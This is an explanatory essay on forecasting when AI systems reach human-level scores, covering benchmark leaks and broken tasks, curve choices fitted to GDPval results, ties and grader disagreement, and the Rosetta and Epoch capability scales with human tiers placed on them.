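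Leaked answers steepen a trend when newer models have seen more of them. Suppose a model can solve 50 percent of the tasks on its own this year, and its successor can solve 60 percent next year. If the successor has also memorised the answers to a fifth of the tasks, it gets all of those right and 60 percent of the rest, so it scores 68 percent. The apparent gain is 18 points instead of 10. If humans score 80 percent, the forecaster would expect the next models to reach parity eight months later, when the true trend would take two years. If both models had memorised the same fifth, they would score 60 and 68 percent. Both scores would be too high, but the slope would be slightly too shallow.

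OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and frontier models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

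The best model had already scored 80.3 percent, so the ceiling cannot be set at 70 percent. Scores can be this high partly because some faults raise them. The engineers named weak tests, which let incomplete solutions pass, as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark. Even if those tasks are left out of the engineers' count of broken tasks, the count implies a ceiling of about 75 percent. Models must therefore have passed some of the other broken tasks, perhaps by guessing an unstated requirement or remembering the original fix. OpenAI found some leaked answers in SWE-bench Pro, though fewer than in SWE-bench Verified. The share of broken tasks is thus a reason to be cautious about the scores, but it cannot be used to correct them.

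Hidden tasks give some protection, and comparing scores on them with scores on the other tasks is a way to check for leaks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI used for testing. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those 28 and 55 percent of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. A leak would normally produce the opposite pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant.

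### Hard when new, retired when solved

People who build benchmarks usually look for tasks that current models fail, since a test that every model passes cannot show differences between them. ARC Prize designs its puzzles to be easy for people and hard for AI, and it releases a new version roughly once a year.

When a new benchmark includes only tasks that a current model failed, the early part of its curve is hard to interpret. Suppose a team writes 1,000 tasks, gives the best model one attempt at each, and keeps the 500 that it fails. If the model had an even chance on every task, it would score about 50 percent on a second attempt at those 500 without having improved. Models may also fail a new test for a narrow reason that developers can fix quickly, such as an unfamiliar format. In both cases, scores on the new benchmark rise faster than AI is improving in general.

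Scores on ARC Prize's three benchmarks changed at very different rates in the summer of 2026. All the ARC-AGI-3 scores here come from the official harness without the provider's memory features.

| Model | Released | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% |

Scores rose 55 points in two months on the newest benchmark, but only one point on the oldest. Some of the 55 points reflect real progress, and ARC Prize calls Astra a noticeable step up in capability. But neither rate is a good estimate of how fast AI was improving across all tasks, because scores on the older benchmarks had almost no room left to rise and ARC Prize had built the newest around what AI could not yet do.

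Averaging over only the benchmarks still in use can cause the opposite error, understating progress. Suppose models score 20 percent on each of four benchmarks, and a year later they score 95, 90, 40 and 30 percent. Researchers retire the first two as solved. The remaining two gained an average of 15 points, while all four gained about 44. The average gain is lower for the remaining two because they are the benchmarks on which AI improved most slowly. Adding a new benchmark on which every model scores near zero lowers the average further. Forecasters can reduce this error by fixing the list of benchmarks at the start and keeping the solved ones in the record.

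### The data table to publish

A reader can check for most of these problems if the forecaster publishes the data behind the trend. Epoch AI does this for its capability index, with each model's release date, score and 90 percent confidence interval. For a single benchmark, each row should give:

- the exact model version, its release date and, separately, the test date;
- the score, its margin of error and the number of tasks;
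- the benchmark version, and whether the tasks were public or hidden;
- the scoring rule, including any partial credit and the number of attempts;
- the harness, tools and effort setting;
- the spending limit and the actual cost;
- who ran the test, and whether they also make the model;
- any known faulty tasks or leaked answers.

The forecaster should also list the models left out of the series, with the reason for each.

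## Fitting a trend to one benchmark

Once forecasters have a human score and a consistent series of model scores, they choose a curve to fit to the series, normally one of three. In the formulas below, t is the time since the first score, s is the score in percent, and p is the same score as a fraction, so 40 percent is 0.4.

- A straight line in points, s = s₀ + a·t. The score rises by the same number of points every year.
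- Exponential growth, s = s₀·e^(r·t). The score grows by the same proportion every year and doubles every ln 2 / r years.
- A straight line in logits, ln(p/(1−p)) = c + b·t. The logit, on the left, is the logarithm of the odds of success. The odds grow by the same factor every year, which produces an S-curve in percentages.

### Where each curve fails

The first two curves eventually predict impossible scores above 100 percent. A model that starts at 40 percent and gains 20 points a year reaches 100 after three years and 120 after four. If its score doubled every year instead, it would pass 100 after about 16 months. Exponential growth suits quantities without an upper limit, such as the length of task a model can complete, but it can describe only the early part of a capped score's rise. When p is small, 1−p is close to 1, so the logit is almost the same as ln p and the S-curve looks exponential.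 You therefore can't tell from low scores which of these two curves is right.

A trend line fitted in logits never reaches 100 percent, but models sometimes do. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) lists a score of 100.0 percent on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition. The logit of a perfect score is infinite, so a forecaster has to leave the result out or replace it with a slightly lower score, and the choice affects the slope of the line.

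The logit line also fails when faulty tasks keep the highest achievable score below 100 percent. If no model can legitimately score above 85 percent, the fitted line will still climb towards 100. A forecaster who knows this ceiling can use it in place of the 1 in the formula, but the ceiling is hard to estimate from a count of broken tasks, as the case of SWE-bench Pro shows.

### Why steady progress looks uneven

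The table follows a model series that gains exactly one logit a year.

| Year | Logit | Score | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 11.9% | |
| 1 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 points |
| 2 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 points |
| 3 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 4 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 points |
| 5 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 points |
| 6 | 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 points |

At any moment, the score rises at a rate of b·p·(1−p). With b at one logit a year, the rate is 25 points a year at a score of 50 percent, 9 points at 90 percent and 1 point at 99 percent. The gains shrink because fewer failures remain. The failure rate falls from 11.9 to 4.7 percent in year 5 and from 4.7 to 1.8 percent in year 6. The remaining failures fall by about 60 percent in each of these years, but the gain in points in year 6 is less than half the gain in year 5.

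Progress was steady in logits, although the percentages make it look as if it sped up in year 2 and stalled in year 5. Real models may not improve this steadily. The logit line is a convenient assumption that keeps predicted scores below the cap, and a forecaster should check it against the scores like any other assumption.

### How GDPval produces a score

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, is a useful test of these curves because its top score rose from about 12 to 85 percent in two years. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe in *GDPval* how it was built. OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US GDP and chose the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference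 files, and a professional's finished work, such as a document or spreadsheet. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation, and the paper's scores come from these.

Experts in the same occupation read the request and rank two or more pieces of work without being told who or what produced them. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. For the paper's main results, OpenAI ran each model three times on each task and had three experts grade each result, which comes to 1,980 comparisons per model. The experts could sometimes guess the source, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

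The margin of error for a score near 50 percent is probably between about 2 and 7 points either way. It would be about 2 points if all 1,980 comparisons were independent, but each task accounts for nine of them, and a model that suits a task will tend to win all nine. Treating only the 220 tasks as independent gives a margin of nearly 7 points.

The table gives each model's win-or-tie rate. The scores for GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 come from the paper, and the rest come from OpenAI's launch announcements, including *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

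| Model | Released | Wins or ties | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 12.5% | −1.95 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 35.2% | −0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 47.6% | −0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 38.8% | −0.46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 70.9% | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 83.0% | 1.59 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 84.9% | 1.73 |

The figures in the first two rows, for GPT-4o and o3, probably include ties. The paper's table of win rates defines a win as work that the expert rated better, which would exclude ties. But it lists GPT-5 at 39.0 percent, which is almost exactly the 38.8 percent that OpenAI later published for wins or ties and well above the 35.5 percent for clear wins.

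The later rows also break some of the rules for a consistent series. According to the GPT-5.4 announcement, OpenAI ran GPT-5.4 at a slightly higher effort setting than GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked. Some of the gains will have come from these changes.

### The crossing date from two models

Suppose a forecaster in September 2025 wanted to predict when AI would reach 50 percent on GDPval, and had only the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5. The two models came out 451 days apart.

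The score rose by 26.3 points, or 0.0583 points a day. At that rate, the remaining 11.2 points would take 192 days, so a straight line reaches 50 percent on 15 February 2026. In logits, the score rose by 1.490, or 0.00330 a day. Fifty percent is a logit of zero, and the remaining 0.456 would take 138 days, so a straight line in logits reaches 50 percent on 23 December 2025. An exponential curve through the same two scores doubles about every nine months and reaches 50 percent on 16 November 2025.

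The starting score has little effect on these dates. If GPT-4o had scored 13.7 percent instead of 12.5, the straight line would cross on 24 February and the logit line on 2 January.

The choice of curve matters much more when the human baseline is high. The next table extends the same three curves to other targets.

| Target | Exponential | Straight line | Logit line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | November 2025 | February 2026 | December 2025 |
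| 75% | April 2026 | April 2027 | November 2026 |
| 95% | July 2026 | March 2028 | June 2028 |
| 99% | August 2026 | June 2028 | October 2029 |

The three dates fall within about three months of each other for a target of 50 percent, but are more than three years apart for a target of 99 percent. The logit line reaches 75 percent before the straight line because it is steepest in the middle, but it reaches 95 percent later because it flattens near the top.

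All three curves gave forecasts that were far too low for GPT-5.2. For the day OpenAI released it, the straight line gives 46 percent, the logit line 49 percent and the exponential curve 53 percent, but GPT-5.2 scored 70.9 percent. These errors of 18 to 25 points are much larger than the 7-point spread among the forecasts.

### One more model moves the date by months

The forecaster in this example left out the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, which came out two days before GPT-5 and scored 47.6 percent, almost nine points higher than GPT-5. A series limited to record-setting models would include Claude Opus 4.1 and drop GPT-5.

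| Models in the fit | Straight line reaches 50% | Logit line reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 15 February 2026 | 23 December 2025 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 | 14 November 2025 | 19 October 2025 |
| GPT-4o and Opus 4.1 | 5 September 2025 | 28 August 2025 |

Replacing GPT-5 with Opus 4.1 makes the straight line's date more than five months earlier, while switching from a straight line to logits changes it by less than two months. With Opus 4.1 as the latest model, both lines cross 50 percent before 25 September 2025, the day OpenAI announced the benchmark in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025). A forecaster interested in AI in general should use the best model from any company. GPT-5 is the right choice only for a forecast about OpenAI's models.

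Both lines through Opus 4.1 were still 10 to 13 points below GPT-5.2's score. An exponential curve through GPT-4o and Opus 4.1 came much closer, giving 69.7 percent for the day GPT-5.2 was released. But the same curve reaches 100 percent on 11 April 2026, twelve days before GPT-5.5 came out with 84.9 percent, so one accurate prediction was poor evidence that the curve had the right shape.

Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that the scores of OpenAI's frontier models had risen "roughly linearly" over time. That is a fair description of the early scores, but it doesn't show that a straight line is the best way to extend them. The o3 model, released between GPT-4o and GPT-5, provides a small test. A straight line between those two models' scores gives 32 percent on the day of o3's release, the logit line 30 percent and the exponential curve 29 percent. o3 scored 35.2 percent. The straight line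 comes closest, but the three estimates differ by only three points, which is within the uncertainty of a single GDPval score.

### The LessWrong forecast and what followed

In autumn 2025, a LessWrong post fitted a straight line to the scores, in logits, of three models that had each set a record, presumably GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. According to the post, a model released that autumn would already beat the professionals on an average task, and experts would prefer the AI's work 75 percent of the time by mid-2026 and 95 percent of the time by late 2027.

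The post describes the scores as the share of comparisons in which experts prefer the AI's work and does not mention ties, but Opus 4.1's 47.6 percent includes them. A logit line fitted to the paper's figures for the three models reaches 50 percent in early September 2025, 75 percent at the end of May 2026 and 95 percent in late August 2027. Those dates are close enough to the post's to suggest that it used win-or-tie rates.

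The forecast was too cautious about the win-or-tie rate. GPT-5.4 scored 83.0 percent in March 2026, passing 75 percent, and GPT-5.2 Pro, a more expensive version of GPT-5.2, had already scored 74.1 percent in December. If the forecast meant how often experts would prefer the AI's work, it is harder to check, because OpenAI's announcements of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 include only the combined rate of wins and ties. GPT-5.2 Pro won outright in 60.0 percent of comparisons.

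Logits help show how much of the slowdown after December 2025 came from the approaching ceiling. The rate rose by 7.8 points a month from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, by 4.4 points a month from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and by 1.2 points a month from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. In logits, the monthly gains were 0.33, 0.25 and 0.09. The first slowdown is much smaller in logits than in points, so most of it came from the ceiling. The second is still large in logits and might be real, but the two models are only seven weeks apart and the gain of 1.9 points is within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3 percent, slightly below the standard GPT-5.5, which also suggests that differences of two or three points mean little.

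At 0.09 logits a month, the slowest pace in the series, the rate would reach 95 percent around June 2027, still earlier than the post's date. We may never know whether it does, because OpenAI has changed the measure. For the July 2026 models, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists results on GDPval-AA v2, a version of the benchmark adapted by the testing company Artificial Analysis. These results are Elo ratings, a chess system that rates competitors by their results against each other. GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 1,748 and GPT-5.5 1,494. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means the newer model would be expected to win about 81 percent of their comparisons.

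Elo ratings have no ceiling, and equal steps in Elo are equal steps in the log-odds of winning, so they suit a straight-line trend. But ratings that compare models with each other cannot extend a series of scores that compare models with professionals unless someone rates the professionals too. The latest rating also fell, with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September flagship, about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA v2, though Astra did better on several other tests of professional work (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

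### Ties and the 50 percent line

If ties are possible, a win-or-tie rate of 50 percent is too low a threshold for parity. Suppose two equally good workers tie in 10 percent of comparisons. Each wins 45 percent, so each has a win-or-tie rate of 55 percent. More generally, if a share T of comparisons are ties, equally good workers each have a rate of (1 + T)/2. A model with a win-or-tie rate of 50 percent, when 10 percent of comparisons are ties, has won 40 percent and lost 50 percent, so it is still worse than the professional.

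OpenAI published enough detail with GPT-5.2 to show how much this matters. The "Ties as half a win" column is calculated from the wins and ties, and the last column comes from a version of the grading that did not allow ties.

| Model | Wins or ties | Clear wins | Ties | Ties as half a win | No ties allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 35.5% | 3.3% | 37.2% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 49.8% | 21.1% | 60.4% | 61.0% |
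| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 60.0% | 14.1% | 67.1% | 67.6% |

More than half of the 32-point rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 came from ties, since clear wins rose by only 14 points. With 21.1 percent of comparisons tied, a model equal to the experts would score about 60.6 percent, not 50. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9 percent, so OpenAI's claim that it performed at or above expert level on these tasks holds up, but by about 10 points rather than 21.

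Counting only clear wins would be misleading in the other direction. GPT-5.2 won 49.8 percent of comparisons but lost only 29.1 percent. Counting each tie as half a win avoids both problems, because two equally good workers then always score 50 percent. For all three models, this calculation comes within a point of the result without ties. Epoch AI notes that the public GDPval leaderboard reports both a win rate and a rate that includes ties, so a forecaster can calculate the half-tie score for any model with both figures. A forecaster who lacks either figure is likely to put the 50 percent crossing date too early.

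### File formats and disagreement between graders

GDPval scores depend on the work's appearance as well as its content. Opus 4.1 did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, while GPT-5 did best on plain text. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Opus 4.1 was particularly good at layout and GPT-5 at accuracy, and that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Black squares appeared in more than half of the PDFs it produced.

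OpenAI then gave GPT-5 a longer prompt with instructions to turn each file into images and inspect them before finishing. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 percent, and the model's win rate rose by 5 points. Adding those 5 points to GPT-5's score in the two-model example would move the straight line's crossing date more than three months earlier, from 15 February 2026 to 4 November 2025, even though the model itself was the same.

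Employers care about formatting, so it belongs in the score. But a formatting fault can disappear all at once, and the resulting jump in the score is weak evidence of how fast models are improving at the analysis inside the file.

Two expert graders gave the same verdict 71 percent of the time, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they rated the model's work as better about 23 percent of the time.

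Disagreement between experts pulls scores towards 50 percent. Suppose one piece of work is truly better in every comparison, there are no ties, and each expert picks the better one with probability q. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so an agreement rate of 71 percent means q² + (1−q)² = 0.71, which makes q about 0.82. A model that was truly better every time would then score only 82 percent. GPT-5.5 scored higher, at 84.9 percent, partly because its score includes ties and probably also because experts make fewer mistakes when one piece is much better. Still, disagreement is a good reason to distrust a forecast date for 95 percent, because a model could score that high only if its work was so clearly good that experts almost stopped disagreeing about it. A forecast date for 50 percent is safer, because random disagreement pulls scores towards 50 percent from both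 sides but doesn't push them across it.

### Epoch AI's method

Epoch AI fits trends more carefully in its study of AI in 2030. It keeps only the scores of models that were plausibly the best when their results appeared. Next, it rescales each score so that random guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1:

rescaled score = (score − chance score) / (100 − chance score)

On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25 percent, so a raw score of 40 is rescaled to (40 − 25) / 75, or 0.2. Without this correction, a model that only guessed would appear to be a quarter of the way to a perfect score. GDPval doesn't need the correction because a worthless document would lose nearly every comparison.

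Epoch AI then fits an S-curve to the scores over time and adds a 90 percent prediction interval, a range that should contain nine out of ten new scores if the curve is right. It notes that this method has been used before as a baseline, particularly once scores have reached the middle of the range. The curve uses only dates and scores, with no separate terms for computing power or data. Epoch AI acknowledges that errors in a benchmark's answers may make a perfect score impossible, but expects this to have little effect on the fit because most of its scores are well below the ceiling.

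A similar interval for GDPval shows how little three scores can support. The table uses the logit line through GPT-4o, o3 and Opus 4.1.

| Model | Forecast | 90% interval | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60% | 49–69% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 57–77% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 61–81% | 84.9% |

The three early scores lie almost exactly on a line, but with so few scores the interval is still about 20 points wide. All three later scores were above that interval. The calculation assumes that progress continues at the same rate and that scores scatter around the line as they did before. It does not account for a change of pace, a better file-checking routine or a rise in ties from 3 to 21 percent of comparisons. Epoch AI similarly warns that its own intervals show the range that current trends suggest, and that the full uncertainty is larger.

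## Placing models and human groups on one scale

A single benchmark rarely lasts long enough to support a forecast several years ahead. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which means scores get too close to the ceiling to distinguish between models. A harder benchmark can't measure earlier progress, because older models all score near zero on it. For example, the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0 percent on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable.

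In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combine the results of many benchmarks into one long series. They give every model a capability score and every benchmark a difficulty score, both on the same scale. A forecaster can then compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, and extend a trend past the point where any one benchmark saturates.

### The Rosetta equation

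The equation gives the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent.
- α is the benchmark's slope, or how quickly scores rise with capability. It is high when the tasks are about equally hard and low when they range from easy to very hard.
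- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1.

The logit of the expected score is therefore α(C − D). The expected score follows the same S-curve that forecasters fit to a single benchmark, but as a function of capability instead of time.

Suppose models A and B took different tests, and a third model, L, took both.

| Model | Test X | Test Y |
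|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | not tested |
| B | not tested | 40% |
| L | 90% | 50% |

If both tests have a slope of 2 and test X has a difficulty of 0, L's 90 percent on X, a logit of 2.20, gives it a capability of 2.20 / 2 = 1.10. L scored 50 percent on Y, so Y's difficulty is also 1.10. A's 80 percent on X is a logit of 1.39, so its capability is 0.69. B's 40 percent on Y is a logit of −0.41, so its capability is 0.20 below Y's difficulty, or 0.90. B is therefore more capable than A, although its score was half of A's. The equation also predicts that B should score about 86 percent on X and A about 31 percent on Y.

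In practice the slopes are unknown too, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer, because those models do little to link the tests. The scores don't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit, so they gave WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

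The fit uses no release dates, yet the capability of record-setting models rises in a roughly straight line over time. GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. Their capability grows by about 0.55 units a year (95 percent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67) and at that rate would reach about 4.4 by October 2028.

A single number cannot show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Claude models do better than the equation predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, a geography test that uses images. The difficulty of the newest benchmarks is also uncertain, because few models have done well on them and scores near zero give little information about how hard a test is. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated these difficulties.

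### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the method to a growing collection of results and publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It chose the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index has no maximum, and a gain of ten points should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. These models score 1.81 and 2.65 in the Rosetta paper, so one Rosetta unit equals about 24 ECI points.

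The table shows some of the record scores.

| Model | Released | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

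The record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI estimates a pace of 6 points a year for models without this feature. The Rosetta paper estimates the recent pace at 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points, which is close to the 14 points above. At 14 points a year, the interval around Claude Fable 5's score extends nearly three months of progress in either direction.

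Progress probably sped up before the first reasoning models came out. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier's pace changed most clearly in April 2024, rising from 0.35 units a year to 0.69, or from roughly 8 ECI points a year to 16. The statistical evidence alone is weak. The researchers had decided to count only a doubling as an acceleration, and the increase was 1.95-fold. Their procedure also produced false positives an average of 38 percent of the time on simulated data with no acceleration. But data on the length of tasks that AI can complete show a similar change in 2024, and reasoning models are a plausible cause of much of the later growth.

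A forecaster has to decide which period's pace to extrapolate. Gaining one Rosetta unit takes 2.8 years at the earlier pace and less than 1.5 years at the later one. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 0.55 units per year averages over both periods, so it will be too low if the recent pace continues.

The latest value is less certain than those in the table. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and a secondary source reports an ECI near 174. Extending the trend from Claude Fable 5 gives about 168 for that date, so a score of 174 would be almost five months ahead of the trend. Because the score is secondhand and has no interval, it doesn't justify a steeper trend line.

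Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds results, which can slightly change the scores of old models, so all the scores in a trend should come from the same edition. Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. These are better suited to a forecast about one profession, but their scores need careful interpretation. A mathematics score of 160 means the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160.

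### Human groups as if they were models

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed people on the Rosetta scale by entering human groups into the data as if they were models. If a group scored 70 percent on a benchmark, the equation estimates the group's capability from that score.

The Policy Lab sorted published human scores into tiers. Average humans are crowd workers and other people without special training. Skilled generalists have an advanced education but work outside the test's field, so this tier is the closest to a typical graduate. Domain experts are specialists in the field, and top performers are people such as olympiad medallists. The Policy Lab then fitted a straight line to the scores of the three best models at each date and calculated when the line reached each tier.

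| Human tier | Capability | Crossing date | Benchmarks with a human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 | MMLU, ScienceQA |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | February 2024 | GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, MATH, OSWorld |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | May 2025 | GPQA Diamond, MMLU |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | not given | FrontierMath, PRBench Finance |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 | GeoBench, MATH |

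The 95 percent interval for the top-performer date runs from May 2027 to March 2028. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81, which is between the scores of a single expert and a committee. The Policy Lab gave no crossing date for committees, but a line through its other dates reaches the committee score of 2.97 around November 2025.

### Why the two forecasts seem to disagree

The Policy Lab's line reaches 4.53 in October 2027, while Ho and colleagues' line is at 4.4 a year later. The Policy Lab's dates imply a gain of about 0.82 units a year. At 0.55 units a year, the frontier would reach 4.53 in about January 2029, roughly 15 months after the Policy Lab's date.

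Most of this gap probably comes from the units. The Policy Lab removed eight benchmarks, including WinoGrande, so it had to choose a new zero and refit every score. GPT-5's score rose from 2.65 to 2.81, while Claude 3 Opus's fell from 1.67 to slightly above 1.54. Neither model had changed, but the distance between them grew from 0.98 to just under 1.27 units.

These two models allow a rough conversion between the two scales. On the Policy Lab's scale, top performers are 1.72 units above GPT-5. That is about 1.33 units on the original scale, which puts them near 4.0. Ho and colleagues' trend reaches 4.0 around January 2028, about three months after the Policy Lab's date and within its interval. The remaining difference may come from using the top three models instead of only the record-setters, or from the conversion, which assumes that removing the benchmarks stretched the scale evenly.

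The same conversion puts top performers at about 182 on the ECI. If the frontier advances 14 points a year from Claude Fable 5's score, it would reach that level around November 2027. If Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174 and progress continues from there at the same rate, the date would be about June 2027.

All these dates depend on the estimate of 4.53 for the top performers' capability, and the Policy Lab's interval doesn't include any uncertainty about that estimate. If the true value were half a unit higher or lower, the crossing date would move by about seven months, more than the distance from October 2027 to either end of the interval.

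### How much human data is behind the tiers

Most human groups have only two to four scores. For top performers, *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* lists one score from the best GeoBench player and one from a different person, the olympiad gold medallist who took MATH. The medallist scored 90 percent on MATH problems of every level, whereas the Rosetta data for models use only the hardest level. If the medallist did worse on those problems than on the rest, the 90 percent is too high to compare with the models' scores.

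Other tiers have similar problems. Skilled generalists scored below chance on GPQA Diamond, which shows only that the questions were too hard for them. The equation still treats their score as a measure of ability because it assumes that scores start at zero. The committee's 79.6 percent on PRBench Finance is the rate at which experts agreed with each other, not a score on the tasks.

The domain experts' position on the scale depends partly on two GPQA Diamond scores, 81.2 and 69.7 percent, from different groups of specialists. If that benchmark had a slope of 2, the groups would be 0.32 units apart, or nearly five months of AI progress at the Policy Lab's pace.

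### When the average human outranks the expert

The Policy Lab's results depend heavily on its removal of eight benchmarks, including ARC-AGI, HellaSwag and SimpleBench. The eight are mostly common-sense or visual tests that people find easy. With all 38 benchmarks included, the average human ranks above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert.

This happens because the difficulty scale reflects how hard tests are for AI models. Suppose a model with a capability of 2 scores 50 percent on a common-sense test with a slope of 1. The test then has a difficulty of 2, the same as a science exam on which the model also scores 50 percent. If ordinary people score 90 percent on the common-sense test, a logit of 2.20, the equation gives them a capability of 4.2. That is well above the domain experts' 2.54, even though these people may know no science.

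Scores for the experts on the common-sense test could correct the ranking, but nobody has published any. The experts' results come almost entirely from difficult technical exams, and average people have no scores on the hardest ones. The Policy Lab filled some of the gaps by assuming that generalists and experts would score 100 percent wherever average people had scored above 90 percent. Most of the expert groups then moved back above the average human, but the average human's estimated capability was still too high. The Policy Lab suspects that the missing scores on hard tests explain the remaining error.

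Removing the eight benchmarks is reasonable if the forecast concerns technical and scientific questions, but it also removes many of the tasks on which people most outperformed AI. The December 2022 crossing date therefore does not mean that AI had matched the average person in general, and a forecaster who quotes it should mention the restriction.

A reader made a similar objection in the comments on LessWrong, arguing that the claims could not be true in any ordinary sense because average people, skilled generalists and experts are all still employable. The reader thought the labels obscured a simpler finding, that AI can do increasingly complex tasks. The authors replied that they had limited the claim to technical and scientific benchmarks and had warned that matching experts on those benchmarks does not mean replacing them at work. They also defended the comparison as an empirical result,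 because real experts had taken the tests and scored lower than the leading models.

The reply is right that continued employment does not disprove a claim about test scores. But it overstates the human evidence, because MMLU's expert score is only an estimate. The reader's complaint about the labels is also fair, because "domain expert" sounds like it describes a person's whole ability, when the number behind it comes from two multiple-choice exams.

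### Calibrating separate abilities to the world population

Another approach is to measure difficulty by how many people can do a task, and to keep different abilities apart. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, use 18 scales for abilities such as attention, reasoning and knowledge. They want each level to correspond to a share of the world's population:

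level = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of all people who would answer a question correctly, and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, and one in a hundred at level 2. A puzzle that nearly everyone can solve stays near level 0 however badly AI does on it, which prevents the problem described above, where the average human outranks the expert.

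The calibration has four steps:

1. The researchers collect test questions with a known human success rate for each. Theirs come from the school tests PISA and TIMSS, the reasoning tests ICAR and UK Biobank, and ReliabilityBench, a set of questions for testing language models.
2. A language model rates how much each question demands of each ability, following a published set of rules.
3. A language model receives a description of the people who took the test and their success rate. It then estimates the rate for the whole world, allowing for differences in age, schooling, language and health.
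4. For each ability, the researchers compare the rated levels with the estimated success rates and calculate the base.

The third step is the riskiest because nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues tested this step on a smaller problem by giving language models the results of one subgroup, such as younger participants, and asking for the success rate of everyone who took the test.

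On ICAR, the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, while the subgroups' own rates differed from the full sample's by 6.8 points. On TIMSS, which covers many countries, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true rates at about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted rates. The language models' adjustments therefore seem to have helped on ICAR, the more uniform test, but made the estimates worse on TIMSS. Estimating results for the whole world is harder still, because most people differ from the test-takers in several ways at once.

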